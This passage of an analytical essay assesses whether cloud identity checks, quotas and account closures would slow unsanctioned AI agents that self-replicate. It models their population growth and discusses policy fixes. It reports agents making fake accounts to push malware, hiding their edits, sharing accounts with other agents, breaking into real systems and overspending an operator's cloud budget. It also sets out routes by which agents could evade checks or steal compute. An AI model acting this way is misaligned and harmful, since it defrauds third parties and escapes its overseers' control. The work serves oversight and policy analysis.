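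Strict rules in one country also do little to protect a website that accepts phone numbers from everywhere. University of Cambridge researchers point out that someone can register a fake Facebook account in Russia and use it to post about American elections. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' numbers, so a foreign one stands out. Verifications cost more for those apps, averaging $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, and prices rose by 15 and 12 percent respectively before national elections. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram. If a cloud provider accepted numbers from any country, an agent could likewise buy verification wherever it was cheapest.

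Buying a verification doesn't guarantee an account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with verifications from one big seller and over 90 percent with those from another. Much of the gap came from virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. Microsoft's decision to refuse internet telephone numbers on Azure therefore seems sensible, though it doesn't stop everyone.

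A fake account that gets through registration may not last. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* describes a comparison of social networks in which Facebook blocked newly created fake accounts entirely, while X and Instagram admitted them after a CAPTCHA. The Russian network VKontakte had the strongest barriers, including government-backed identity verification. The prices in the Cambridge index are therefore closer to a minimum than to the full cost of a working account.

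Governments can also restrict the supply. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. They kept selling numbers from other countries, with some sellers apparently operating from inside Russia. In April 2025 Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms, and the index should eventually show whether it raises British prices above ten cents.

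### Documents and faces

An online identity check usually has three parts: document validation, face matching, and a liveness check, which looks for stand-ins such as a printed photo or a mask. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) describes each part separately.

DHS tested all three at a facility in Maryland, in a programme called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. For each measure, it set a "threshold" for acceptable performance and a stricter "goal". It published the results without naming the vendors.

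| Check | Systems tested | Result against the thresholds | Best result at stopping impostors or fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 7 | 2 met the threshold for false acceptances | Accepted 0.88% of fakes |
| Selfie match | 16 | 10 met every threshold | 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons |
| Liveness, with the user taking part | 6 | 3 met the threshold for detecting attacks | Missed no attacks |
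| Liveness, from the image alone | 12 | 1 met the threshold for detecting attacks | Missed 1.7% of attacks |

For the document test, DHS used identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied through its investigators' laboratory. The test set a lenient threshold for the false acceptance rate, which is the share of fakes that a system lets through. The threshold was 10 percent, according to Microblink, the vendor of the best system.

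Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's system accepted 0.88 percent of the fakes and wrongly refused 3.15 percent of the genuine documents. Only one other system met the threshold, at just under 5.7 percent, and it failed a separate test of how often it could process a document at all. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a system that accepted fakes at a higher rate than genuine documents, refusing more than 97 percent of the genuine ones but accepting more than 10 percent of the fakes.

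Another system accepted 13.79 percent of the fakes, nearly 16 times the rate of the best one, but refused only 0.6 percent of the genuine documents. A compute seller that mainly wants to get paid might well prefer it because it turns away fewer customers. The seller may never notice the extra forgeries if the forgers pay their bills.

The selfie systems did far better than the document systems. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test used 1,632 volunteers and three common phone models. Ten of the 16 systems met every threshold, and five met every goal. The goal for false matches was below 0.01 percent, and the best document system accepted fakes at 88 times that rate.

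But the two rates measure different things. A false match happens when software mistakes one person for another, and most of the impostors in the selfie comparisons were other people picked at random. A document system has to catch fakes made to deceive it. Forgers can also study a document and improve their next copy, while impostors can do little to change their faces.

An impostor is more likely to pass if he resembles the person on the document. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person, and only seven of the 16 systems kept such matches to an acceptable level. One leading vendor reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000, still far better than any of the document systems.

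Good face matching doesn't make up for poor document checking, because it only compares the person with the photo on the document. If a forged licence carries the holder's own photo, the software will correctly report a match. A stolen genuine licence contains no forgery for the document check to detect, so the face match has to catch the thief. Because only one of the two checks may be able to catch a given fraud, multiplying their error rates together would make the combined check look much safer than it is.

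An agent working alone has no face, so the liveness check should be its biggest problem. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* concludes that these checks perform better than document validation but far worse than face matching. Among systems that ask the user to do something for the camera, the best stopped every attack but turned away 6 percent of genuine users, one percentage point more than the threshold allowed. Only one of the 12 systems that just analyse the image met the threshold for stopping attacks.

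It's unclear how well these results apply to AI-made fakes, which DHS is only now expanding the programme to target explicitly (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The document tests use genuine and counterfeit IDs and images taken with smartphones (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*), but an agent would more likely generate an image than photograph a physical card. The 2025 error rates could be too low for that kind of attack, or too high for the vendors' current software. DHS didn't release detailed document results from its previous round, which had 12 participants, so there is no public trend.

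All these figures are rates per attempt at a single check, so how much the checks would slow the growth of a population of agents depends on how many times an agent can try again. The figures also cover only individuals, and there seems to be no comparable public test of how often a shell company gets past a check of company documents.

### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

Criminals were opening cloud accounts in bulk well before AI agents could do it. In a campaign called PurpleUrchin, a South African group mined cryptocurrency using free and trial computing from cloud companies, a practice known as "freejacking". The security company Sysdig exposed it in October 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Freejacking Campaign By PurpleUrchin Bypasses Captchas*.

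Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed more than 250 gigabytes of the group's data. Its *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku, a company that hosts web applications. At its peak in November 2022, the group used automation to create three to five GitHub accounts a minute. The researchers traced the activity back to August 2019, about three years before Sysdig exposed it.

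Neither confirmation emails nor CAPTCHAs stopped the group. It got past the CAPTCHAs with simple image software, before language models that could read images were available. Requiring a payment card doesn't seem to have stopped it either. The researchers found unpaid bills on several accounts and concluded that the group had used stolen or fake card details.

The case shows that weak checks can fail tens of thousands of times when the whole process is automatic. It is much weaker evidence about renting powerful machines. Most of the accounts were on free or limited plans, and one of the largest unpaid balances the researchers found was $190, enough to run one copy of a model for only about eight days at a dollar an hour. They suspected that other balances were much larger.

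Mining also suits this kind of theft unusually well because it splits into any number of small, independent jobs, so 100,000 tiny allowances add up to something useful. A large AI model needs a lot of fast memory in one machine or in several closely connected ones, and nobody can assemble that from small allowances of free web hosting. PurpleUrchin's accounts would have been nearly useless for renting GPUs at Runpod, where the customer pays first, or at AWS, if each account had started with a GPU quota of zero.

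An agent that uses a hosted model is closer to PurpleUrchin's position, though it would still have to pay for the model. Losing an account would also set it back more than it did the miners, who took what they could from each one and left the bill unpaid.

### What AI systems have done

In RepliBench's 2025 results, models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* described the same pattern that August. Those models are now well out of date, and the most informative evidence since then comes from a test that went wrong.

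In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a hacking exercise in which each model had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

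In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

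The project was on GitHub, where PurpleUrchin had been mass-producing accounts less than four years earlier. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub's sign-up checks didn't stop the model. A human maintainer stopped it by refusing the code. A member of the public also grew suspicious and opened the code only inside an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

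The incident shows that a current model can open accounts under invented names on a site with light checks, and can decide to do so without anyone suggesting it. But nothing in AISI's account suggests that Mythos 5 had to show an identity document, match a selfie to one or prove that it owned a company, so the incident doesn't show whether a model could pass those checks. Mythos 5 also had no need to rent computing power, because it was working on a task that AISI had set, on machines that AISI had supplied.

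Account reuse is less dramatic but may matter more for the spread of agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its old accounts. Later agents found those accounts and used them without having to pass a sign-up check themselves. The same could happen with an account that somebody had opened using a passport.

The incident also weakens the hope that a well-trained model would refuse to lie on a form, which matters for any provider that relies on customers to state their purpose honestly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said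 that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, although Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic, the company's newer models began the same attack far less often in the replays. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere.

### Human helpers and stolen machines

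None of the error rates above applies to a person who shows their own genuine passport, passes the selfie check and then hands the account to an agent. The check has worked as intended, and DHS marks systems down for refusing such people. Microblink's system accepted about 97 percent of genuine documents, so improving it further would not keep such a person out.

The helper might know what the account is for, might be a stranger who wants the fee and asks no questions, or might think they are working for an ordinary company. Banks have long had this problem with money mules, who let criminals move money through accounts in the mules' own names.

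Fraudsters seem to be using real identities to get around checks. Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports research by Socure suggesting that they are doing this and targeting more businesses. Socure sells identity verification, so it has an interest in making older checks look inadequate. The claim is still plausible, because better detection of forgeries gives fraudsters a reason to look for people with real documents.

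How easily an agent could recruit helpers is much less certain. During the AISI incident, an agent sent messages and files to real people, trying to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, but it failed. Asking someone to open an account for money is a smaller request, and criminals find people willing to do it. But relying on a helper is also risky for the agent. The helper can keep the money, close the account or go to the police, and investigators who trace the account will have a real person to question.

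An agent could avoid identity checks by stealing computing power instead of buying it. It might break into a company's server, or take over a cloud account whose owner passed the checks years ago. Taking over an account could also get around the low quotas on new accounts, because an established business may already have permission to run many machines. Any record of the customer's identity would then lead to the victim.

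Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, separate from the one at AISI, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during hacking tests. The models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

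Anthropic found three of the four cases after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such cases rarely happen by accident, but it doesn't measure how often a model would succeed if it tried to steal a machine to run on.

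After breaking in, an agent running on its own weights would also have to keep using powerful GPUs without the owner noticing. GPUs are expensive enough that many owners monitor how busy they are, and the victim of a hijacked cloud account will eventually get a bill. An agent that sends its requests to a hosted model could hide more easily, because it would need little computing power and could run on an ordinary server. In either case, it would be up to the owner to notice the intruder, because no seller would have had a reason to check its identity.

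## Would the checks cost agents days or months?

An agent could probably get its first machines within days. Growing to thousands of agents is harder, and could take months or never happen if each new batch needs a newly verified account. But if one approval covers the whole population, the checks delay its growth by only days, however large it gets. Nobody has measured how fast unsanctioned agents would spread, so the inputs below are illustrative, except those with a named source.

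### One wait or thirteen

A population that starts with one agent and keeps doubling reaches 10,000 after about 13.3 doublings. If a 14-day identity check delays only the first agent, the population gets there 14 days late. If every doubling has to wait 14 days for new accounts, it gets there about 186 days (roughly six months) late.

The longer figure assumes that each agent applies for room to run only one more agent and can't apply again until that application succeeds. Parallel applications would shorten the delay a lot. If each agent applied for room for nine more at once, the population would grow tenfold with each wait and reach 10,000 after four waits, or 56 days.

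How much a check slows agents also depends on what else they are waiting for. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged test in which a model broke into a vulnerable server and installed a copy of itself, which then did the same to the next server. Three successive copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. A population that doubled every 54 minutes would reach 10,000 in about 12 hours, so almost any wait for approval would make up most of the total time.

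An agent that lives on its earnings would multiply far more slowly. If it earned $200 a week, like the blog-writing agent, and cost $168 a week to run, it would need more than five weeks to save a week's running costs for one new copy. At that rate, 13.3 doublings would take about 16 months even without identity checks. A 14-day application would add nothing if the agent could apply while it was saving, so checks would slow a well-funded population much more than a poor one.

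### When providers close accounts

The doubling sum leaves out closures. A simple model adds them. Suppose providers approve *a* accounts a day, each account carries *q* agents, and an account lasts *L* days on average before the provider closes it. If *N* is the number of agents, its daily change is:

dN/dt = aq − N/L

The first term counts the agents that arrive on new accounts, and the second counts the agents lost with closed ones.

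If *a* = 5, *q* = 4 and *L* = 30, 20 agents arrive each day. A population of 200 loses about seven a day and keeps growing, but a population of 600 loses 20 a day, so growth stops there. The ceiling is always *aqL*, and the population gets halfway to it in about 0.69 × *L* days, or 21 days here.

If agents get 200 approvals a day instead of five, the ceiling rises to 24,000 and the population passes 10,000 on about day 16. The population needs about 84 approvals a day to reach 10,000 at all. Below that rate, including at five a day, the checks prevent a population of that size rather than delay it.

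Halving *L* halves the ceiling, from 600 to 300. After the first week, though, the population would be about 112 instead of 125, because few accounts would have been open long enough to be closed. Closing accounts faster would therefore help keep a population small but do little to stop it from starting.

The ceiling exists because the model fixes *a*. That makes sense if verified identities are scarce and agents can't easily get more, but less sense if every new agent can get accounts of its own. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that spread mainly by hacking, and lets additions rise with the size of the population. In the basic version, the population grows exponentially if each agent's expected additions exceed its expected losses, and shrinks otherwise.

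The same calculation applies to rented accounts. If each account supports four agents and lasts 30 days, a population breaks even when each agent obtains only one new account every 120 days. At one every 30 days, the population would grow from one agent to 10,000 in about 92 days.

Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that cooperation can create a tipping point. If agents share what they find, a large group may succeed at break-ins that a small one can't manage. In one of their hypothetical examples, populations below about 463 die out and larger ones grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable.

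Sharing could also help agents find sellers with weak checks, but it wouldn't give them more passports. Crawley and Tanaka assume that compute and credentials don't run short, and say that scarcity would change how many agents each existing agent can add. A population that relied on verified accounts might therefore grow exponentially while identities were easy to find, then level off as they ran out.

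Both models also assume that losses occur at a steady rate, but a provider that catches one account may find others. According to Heim and colleagues, compute providers already collect card data, internet addresses and device identifiers. In the example with a ceiling of 600, the agents occupy 150 accounts. If many of these shared a card or a device, the provider could close them on the same day. The average account might still last 30 days, but the agent population would repeatedly collapse and start growing again.

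### What decides the inputs

The number of approvals a day depends on how many identities the agents have and how often they can use each one. Applying in parallel helps only until every identity is in use, and reusing identities helps more. If one verified identity could open accounts at ten providers, *a* would be ten times as high for the same supply of identities, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 600 to 6,000.

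*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how checks affect sign-ups. It studied 14,474 domain names that criminals had registered for phishing, and compared the practices of the companies selling them. Restrictions on who could register were associated with 63 percent fewer phishing domains, and checking an email address or phone number before the purchase was associated with 70 percent fewer. Letting software open accounts or register domains was associated with 401 percent more, or about five times as many.

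If approvals for agents changed by the same proportions, restrictions or upfront checks would cut the ceiling of 600 to roughly 200, and automated sign-up would raise it to about 3,000. The 70 percent figure is surprisingly large for a check that costs a few cents to get past. It may partly reflect other differences between careful and careless sellers, since the study found only correlations.

Quotas and deposits determine how many agents an account can hold. For agents that need a GPU, *q* can be zero on a new account at a large cloud but about 80 at Runpod, if each copy costs a dollar an hour. Raising *q* from four to 80 in the example raises the ceiling from 600 to 12,000, so a generous quota can offset much of the effect of a strict identity check. Prepayment constrains the agents, because they must raise the money before they can use the account's capacity and may lose any unspent balance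 when the account closes.

How long accounts last is the hardest input to estimate. There seems to be no published figure for paid accounts running AI agents, and figures for other kinds of abuse vary enormously.

At the short end, Nosyk and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed up for an average of 61 to 70 minutes after appearing on a blocklist. That average excludes the time before anyone noticed the domains, as well as any domains that nobody took down within a month. In the PurpleUrchin mining campaign, the group created and used each GitHub repository within one or two days, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*. Some repositories then disappeared, but the miners may have deleted them.

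Other abuse lasts much longer. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied web addresses that attackers hijacked after the owners left them pointing at abandoned cloud resources. The owners fixed many of the hijacks within 15 days, but more than a third lasted over 65 days. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) found that misleading PDF files on cloud storage services stayed up for six months on average.

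| Kind of abuse | How long it lasted | Ceiling if agents' accounts lasted as long (*a* = 5, *q* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing domains, once on a blocklist | 61 to 70 minutes | About 1 agent |
| Mining repositories on free accounts | 1 to 2 days | 20 to 40 agents |
| Hijacked cloud addresses | Many under 15 days, over a third more than 65 | 300 agents at 15 days, 1,300 at 65 |
| Clickbait PDFs on cloud storage | 6 months on average | About 3,600 agents |

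Phishing victims complain, and some companies look for phishing full time, but a misleading PDF may not bother anyone enough to report it. An agent that attacked people would probably lose its accounts quickly, while one that wrote blog posts and paid its bills might keep them for months.

### Three cases

The ranges below combine published limits with guesses, and a different set of guesses could easily move them by a factor of ten.

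| Case | Inputs | Population the inputs allow | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing human sponsor | 1 to 10 accounts, 80 agents on each | 80 to 800 before any quota increase | 1 to 14 days to start; 12 days to 16 weeks of waiting to reach 10,000 |
| Weakly checked services only | *a* = 20 to 200, *q* = 1 to 4, *L* = 2 to 30 | 40 to 24,000 | Halfway in 1 to 21 days; 10,000 in 16 days at best, otherwise possibly never |
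| Document check for every account | *a* = 0.1 to 5, *q* = 4, *L* = 30 to 180 | 12 to 3,600 | 5 hours to 10 days for the first account; 10,000 never |

**A willing sponsor** could pass the checks with genuine documents and let the agent use the accounts. Qu and colleagues suggest that the motive might be money, since a developer could share a wallet with the agents or take a cut of their earnings. The researchers expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do.

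The first account might take a day, or two weeks if the provider reviews documents and the quota request goes slowly. Growing from 800 agents to 10,000 takes 3.6 doublings, and growing from 80 takes seven. If each quota increase doubles the limit and takes 3 to 14 days, the total delay, including the first account, is between 12 days and 16 weeks. Runpod's limit and the shorter waiting times come from what companies publish. The number of accounts, the two-week waits and the assumption that reviewers keep approving increases are guesses.

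Money would probably be the bigger obstacle. At a dollar an hour each, 10,000 agents would cost $240,000 a day. Few sponsors could pay that, so the agents would generally have to earn it themselves.

An account holder can become a sponsor without meaning to. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an agent with access to its operator's AWS account started five large servers to scan a hobby network and spent $6,531 in 24 hours. It needed no human approval. A server costing $5 to $10 a month would have done the job. The $6,531 could have run about 270 copies of a model for a day at $1 an hour each, but an owner who sees a bill that large will know something is wrong.

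At **weakly checked services**, identity checks hardly limit *a*, as PurpleUrchin's automated sign-ups showed, though most of those accounts were free or limited. The table's values of *a* and *q* are guesses about paid accounts, and its value of *L* is a guess based on the other kinds of abuse.

The top of the range is hard to believe. Keeping 24,000 agents running at a dollar an hour each would cost about $210 million a year, more than 60 times what Akash's customers spent in 2025, so most of the agents would have to rent from marketplaces. A few hundred to a few thousand agents seems more plausible, and they could reach that number within weeks. After that, a shortage of money and machines would be the main limit on their growth.

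**Documents for every account.** An agent has to find a new identity, or a convincing false one, for each account. The five approvals a day at the top of the range are a guess. At the forgery acceptance rates DHS measured, getting five fakes a day past the document check would take about 36 submissions to a weak system, or about 570 to the best one. The agent would still have to pass the liveness check, and that many failures should alert somebody.

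With one approval a day, four agents per account and accounts that last 30 days, the ceiling is 120 agents and the population takes nearly eight weeks to reach 100. In this case, even a small population takes on the order of months to build. This result depends on *q* staying low. If each verified account could grow to hold 80 agents, the ceiling would be 2,400.

### The case for days

One argument that the checks would delay agents by only days is that an agent needs only one seller willing to accept it, one person willing to lend a name, or one account that somebody else has already opened. It can then share the account with its copies, as the agents in the AISI incident did on GitHub.

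An agent can also steal accounts, in which case the checks would not delay it. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that criminals already use stolen cloud credentials to run AI workloads. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes an AI agent that compromised accounts at four services. Microsoft says that cloud providers find it harder to identify cryptocurrency mining inside a legitimate customer's account than abuse of a free trial, so stolen accounts might also stay usable longer than free trials.

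This is more convincing for the first few agents than for thousands, because each theft has to succeed and then go unnoticed. In the test by Air and colleagues, the best freely available model produced a working copy in a third of its attempts, excluding runs in which it refused. The researchers had given each server an easily exploited weakness and no defences. Newer models will do better, but real owners can notice the theft on their bills and change their passwords. A population of agents that relies on theft grows only if it takes over machines faster than it loses them, and nobody has measured either rate outside a laboratory.

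The argument also holds only if quotas matter little. An agent can get started in days with a single approved account, but running 10,000 agents on that account would mean repeatedly requesting more machines, and someone at the provider will eventually want to know what they are for.

### The case for months

The opposite argument is that an agent can copy itself in an hour but can't produce more people with valid passports. If each account needs such a person and providers close linked accounts together, agents will spend most of their effort replacing lost accounts. In the case where every account needs a document check, this limits the number of agents to hundreds or a few thousand, even without special detection of AI.

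The best evidence against a delay of months comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's model Claude, then trained their own models on those answers. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic or another platform banned an account, a new one replaced it.

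In the closure model, the number of open accounts levels off at *aL*, so this network had an *aL* of at least 20,000, compared with 150 in the example. If its accounts lasted 30 days, it needed about 670 new ones a day. With four agents on each account, it could have supported 80,000 agents.

That comparison is probably too generous to the agents. The accounts gave access to a hosted model, not rented machines, companies ran them, and Anthropic doesn't say what identity checks they had passed. The companies also used them lightly, making about 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 per account. An agent sending one request a minute would make 700 in half a day. Heavier use would have been easier to spot, and Anthropic did notice shared payment methods and synchronised traffic in one of the campaigns. Still, the episode shows that an organised group can replace banned accounts on a scale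 that makes a ceiling of 600 look too low.

Another weakness is that abusers can move to a different seller. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier study of China's domain registry, which demanded more paperwork and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Spammers switched to domains run by other registries. A check that reduces abuse by two thirds at one seller may therefore reduce the total by much less if another seller has spare capacity. Other sellers' hardware limits how many agents could switch, and the marketplaces probably have enough for hundreds of agents and perhaps for thousands.

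With the checks that exist in December 2026, the delay for a first agent is therefore more likely to be days than months, and the same is probably true for the first hundred. For 10,000 agents, months is more likely, unless they have a rich sponsor or are very good at stealing machines. Most of that delay would come from quotas, account closures and lack of money. The identity checks would add to it mainly by making accounts harder to replace and easier to link, but would add much less if resellers with thousands of accounts started selling to agents.

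## What would make the checks slow agents more, and what would that cost?

A document check at sign-up would delay an agent once but do little after that, because an approved account can keep growing. To slow a population of thousands, providers would also have to review accounts as they grow, limit how much one person can rent, and tell each other whose accounts they have closed. Honest customers would be subject to these measures too. Industry bodies and human rights groups have objected to the Commerce Department's 2024 draft, which would have required less.

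### Checking renters as well as hosts

Marketplaces that verify the owners of machines could also verify the people who rent the machines, as MicroDC already does. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its domestic and foreign partners, recommends similar checks to internet service providers. Providers would collect proof of identity, bank details and company details to keep out "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints.

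Abusers often use phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them, so the agencies suggest having customers send the provider a code instead of receiving one. This would cost little and might block some of the phone verifications that sell for a few cents.

Verifying renters delays an agent only once if it has a willing helper. It also reduces how far agents can spread if they need a new identity for every account, but only while each account stays small.

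### Checks above a compute threshold

Egan and Heim's scheme would check customers whose chips perform more than a set total number of calculations. It would cover providers with enough advanced chips to take a customer past that threshold, which in practice means the big clouds. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total without looking at anyone's code or data.

A provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50 percent of the threshold and another at 80 percent. By 100 percent, it would have to identify the company and its owners, check their details against government registries and have a general description of the project. If the customer hadn't passed these checks by then, the provider would cut off access.

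The provider would report only "high-risk" customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggest including companies on sanctions or export-control lists, those with strong links to a country of concern, those asking for far more compute than leading models normally need, and customers whose source of funds is unclear. An agent paying from an unhosted wallet could easily fit the last description, though no one would ask about its funds unless it grew large enough. The government could order the provider to pause or end service to a reported customer.

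The scheme suits the training of large models. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, because training a leading model takes thousands of connected chips and usually a negotiation with a sales team. Agents that run models already trained don't need thousands of connected chips and can rent a few at a time.

Existing thresholds have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order on AI and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that all three set thresholds for training a model but none for running one.

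Even if a training threshold did count running agents, it would take a long time to catch a small group. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for a customer's compute:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. An agent running on eight of them at 40 percent utilisation uses about 10^23 operations a year, about a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

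| Agents on one account | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 100 years |
| 100 | About 1 year |
| 1,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | About 4 days |

The threshold therefore sets a very high limit on what one unverified account can hold. A population of 1,000 agents spread over 100 accounts would take ten years to reach it on any of them. In Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made the related criticism that a threshold would probably miss harmful tools such as facial recognition, which need far less compute than large language models.

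The threshold would have to be about 1,200 times lower to catch a single agent running on eight chips within a month. It would then cover every startup and university group that rents eight H100s for a month. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold low enough to cover all AI models because it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. They also suggested a compromise, with a full check above the threshold and a light check for all cloud customers, and the light check would matter more for agents.

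### Reviewing accounts as they grow

A new review at each quota increase delays agents each time and can also stop them altogether. If each review had a one-in-five chance of catching an agent, only about 21 percent of accounts would get through the seven doublings from 80 agents to 10,000. This assumes that each reviewer judges independently, but a story that satisfied one reviewer will probably satisfy the next.

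Rechecking the same passport would add a wait but no information. Requiring a new selfie would be more useful, because a helper who had sold an account for a single fee would have to come back for each check and might want more money. Egan and Heim also suggest rechecking customers who buy more than their stated project should need, or whose usage doesn't match the stated purpose.

After a year of discussions with cloud companies and other experts, Kelly and Saade argue in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* that providers should manage risk throughout an account's life. They think that a check at enrolment alone costs too much for the risk it removes. Later reviews would delay customers whose legitimate projects grow suddenly, just when they need more machines. Providers could reduce that problem by approving small increases automatically and reviewing an account only when it doubles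 in size.

### Limiting what one person can rent

A limit on accounts per verified person would directly cap the number of agents each identity could support. If each person could have one account with 80 agents, 10,000 agents would need 125 people. With four agents per account, they would need 2,500. An agent might recruit or impersonate a handful of people, but 125 helpers would be a sizeable criminal organisation, and any of them could go to the police.

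The limit has to cover machines as well as accounts, or a customer could keep adding machines to the one permitted account. It also has to apply across providers. Egan and Heim expect each provider to spot a single customer posing as several, and think most already try to, but that doesn't stop someone from opening one account at each of ten companies. A strict limit on accounts would annoy ordinary businesses, which often keep separate accounts for different teams. A limit on how many machines they could run before a review would probably bother them less.

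### Sharing records and closing accounts faster

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among other providers or countries. Shared records of closed accounts would make this harder and could have a large effect on the ceiling.

In the closure model, using each verified identity at ten providers raised the ceiling from 600 agents to 6,000. The ceiling would drop back to 600 if all ten providers closed an identity's accounts as soon as one of them did. An account that would last an average of 30 days on its own, with the same chance of discovery every day, would then last an average of three, because the discovery of any one of the ten would close them all. Real providers would take longer to act, and they would miss accounts under other names.

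Companies might not need to show each other their customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest. Kelly and Saade propose a consortium that would use federated learning, in which companies train a shared detection system without pooling their data. The consortium would start with American providers of all sizes, add reputable foreign ones later, and exclude government agencies from its standing membership. Competitors may also worry that sharing information breaks antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want official guidance or legislation to settle whether it does.

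Sharing records also spreads mistakes. If a thief used someone's identity to rent machines for an agent, the victim could lose access to every provider at once. CISA and its partners advise companies that block suspect network addresses to record their reasons and answer complaints promptly. A shared list of people would need at least those safeguards.

Providers could also close accounts sooner, which would lower the ceiling in proportion, but it is hard to identify which accounts to close. Kelly and Saade note that malicious accounts may sit idle for long periods or behave normally, and they hope AI will detect patterns that people miss. But Qu and colleagues expect the most advanced agents to track bans and change their tactics, which would make their accounts last longer again.

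Closing suspicious accounts quickly also risks mistakes, which can take an honest company's website offline. A provider could instead stop a suspicious account from adding machines while staff contact the holder, which would limit the agents' growth with less risk to everyone else.

### Privacy, and people without papers

The Commerce draft was aimed at foreigners, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and data centres, says a provider can't be sure who is foreign without checking everyone. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) shares CDT's worry about hackers and warns that governments would demand the stored data. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) adds that other governments could copy the rule to go after dissidents and journalists.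 ITIF sees new privacy risks in both creating and sharing customer information, and the risk from sharing is a problem for any common list of closed accounts.

Providers could reduce the risk by keeping less data, as Google does with card images. They could record that a customer had passed a check and who carried it out, then delete the passport image. Investigators would then have less evidence.

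The privacy objection is hardest to answer where the checks would be most useful against agents. A rule that covers an agent on a $5 server also covers everyone else who rents one, while a rule for customers who spend $50 million affects a few companies.

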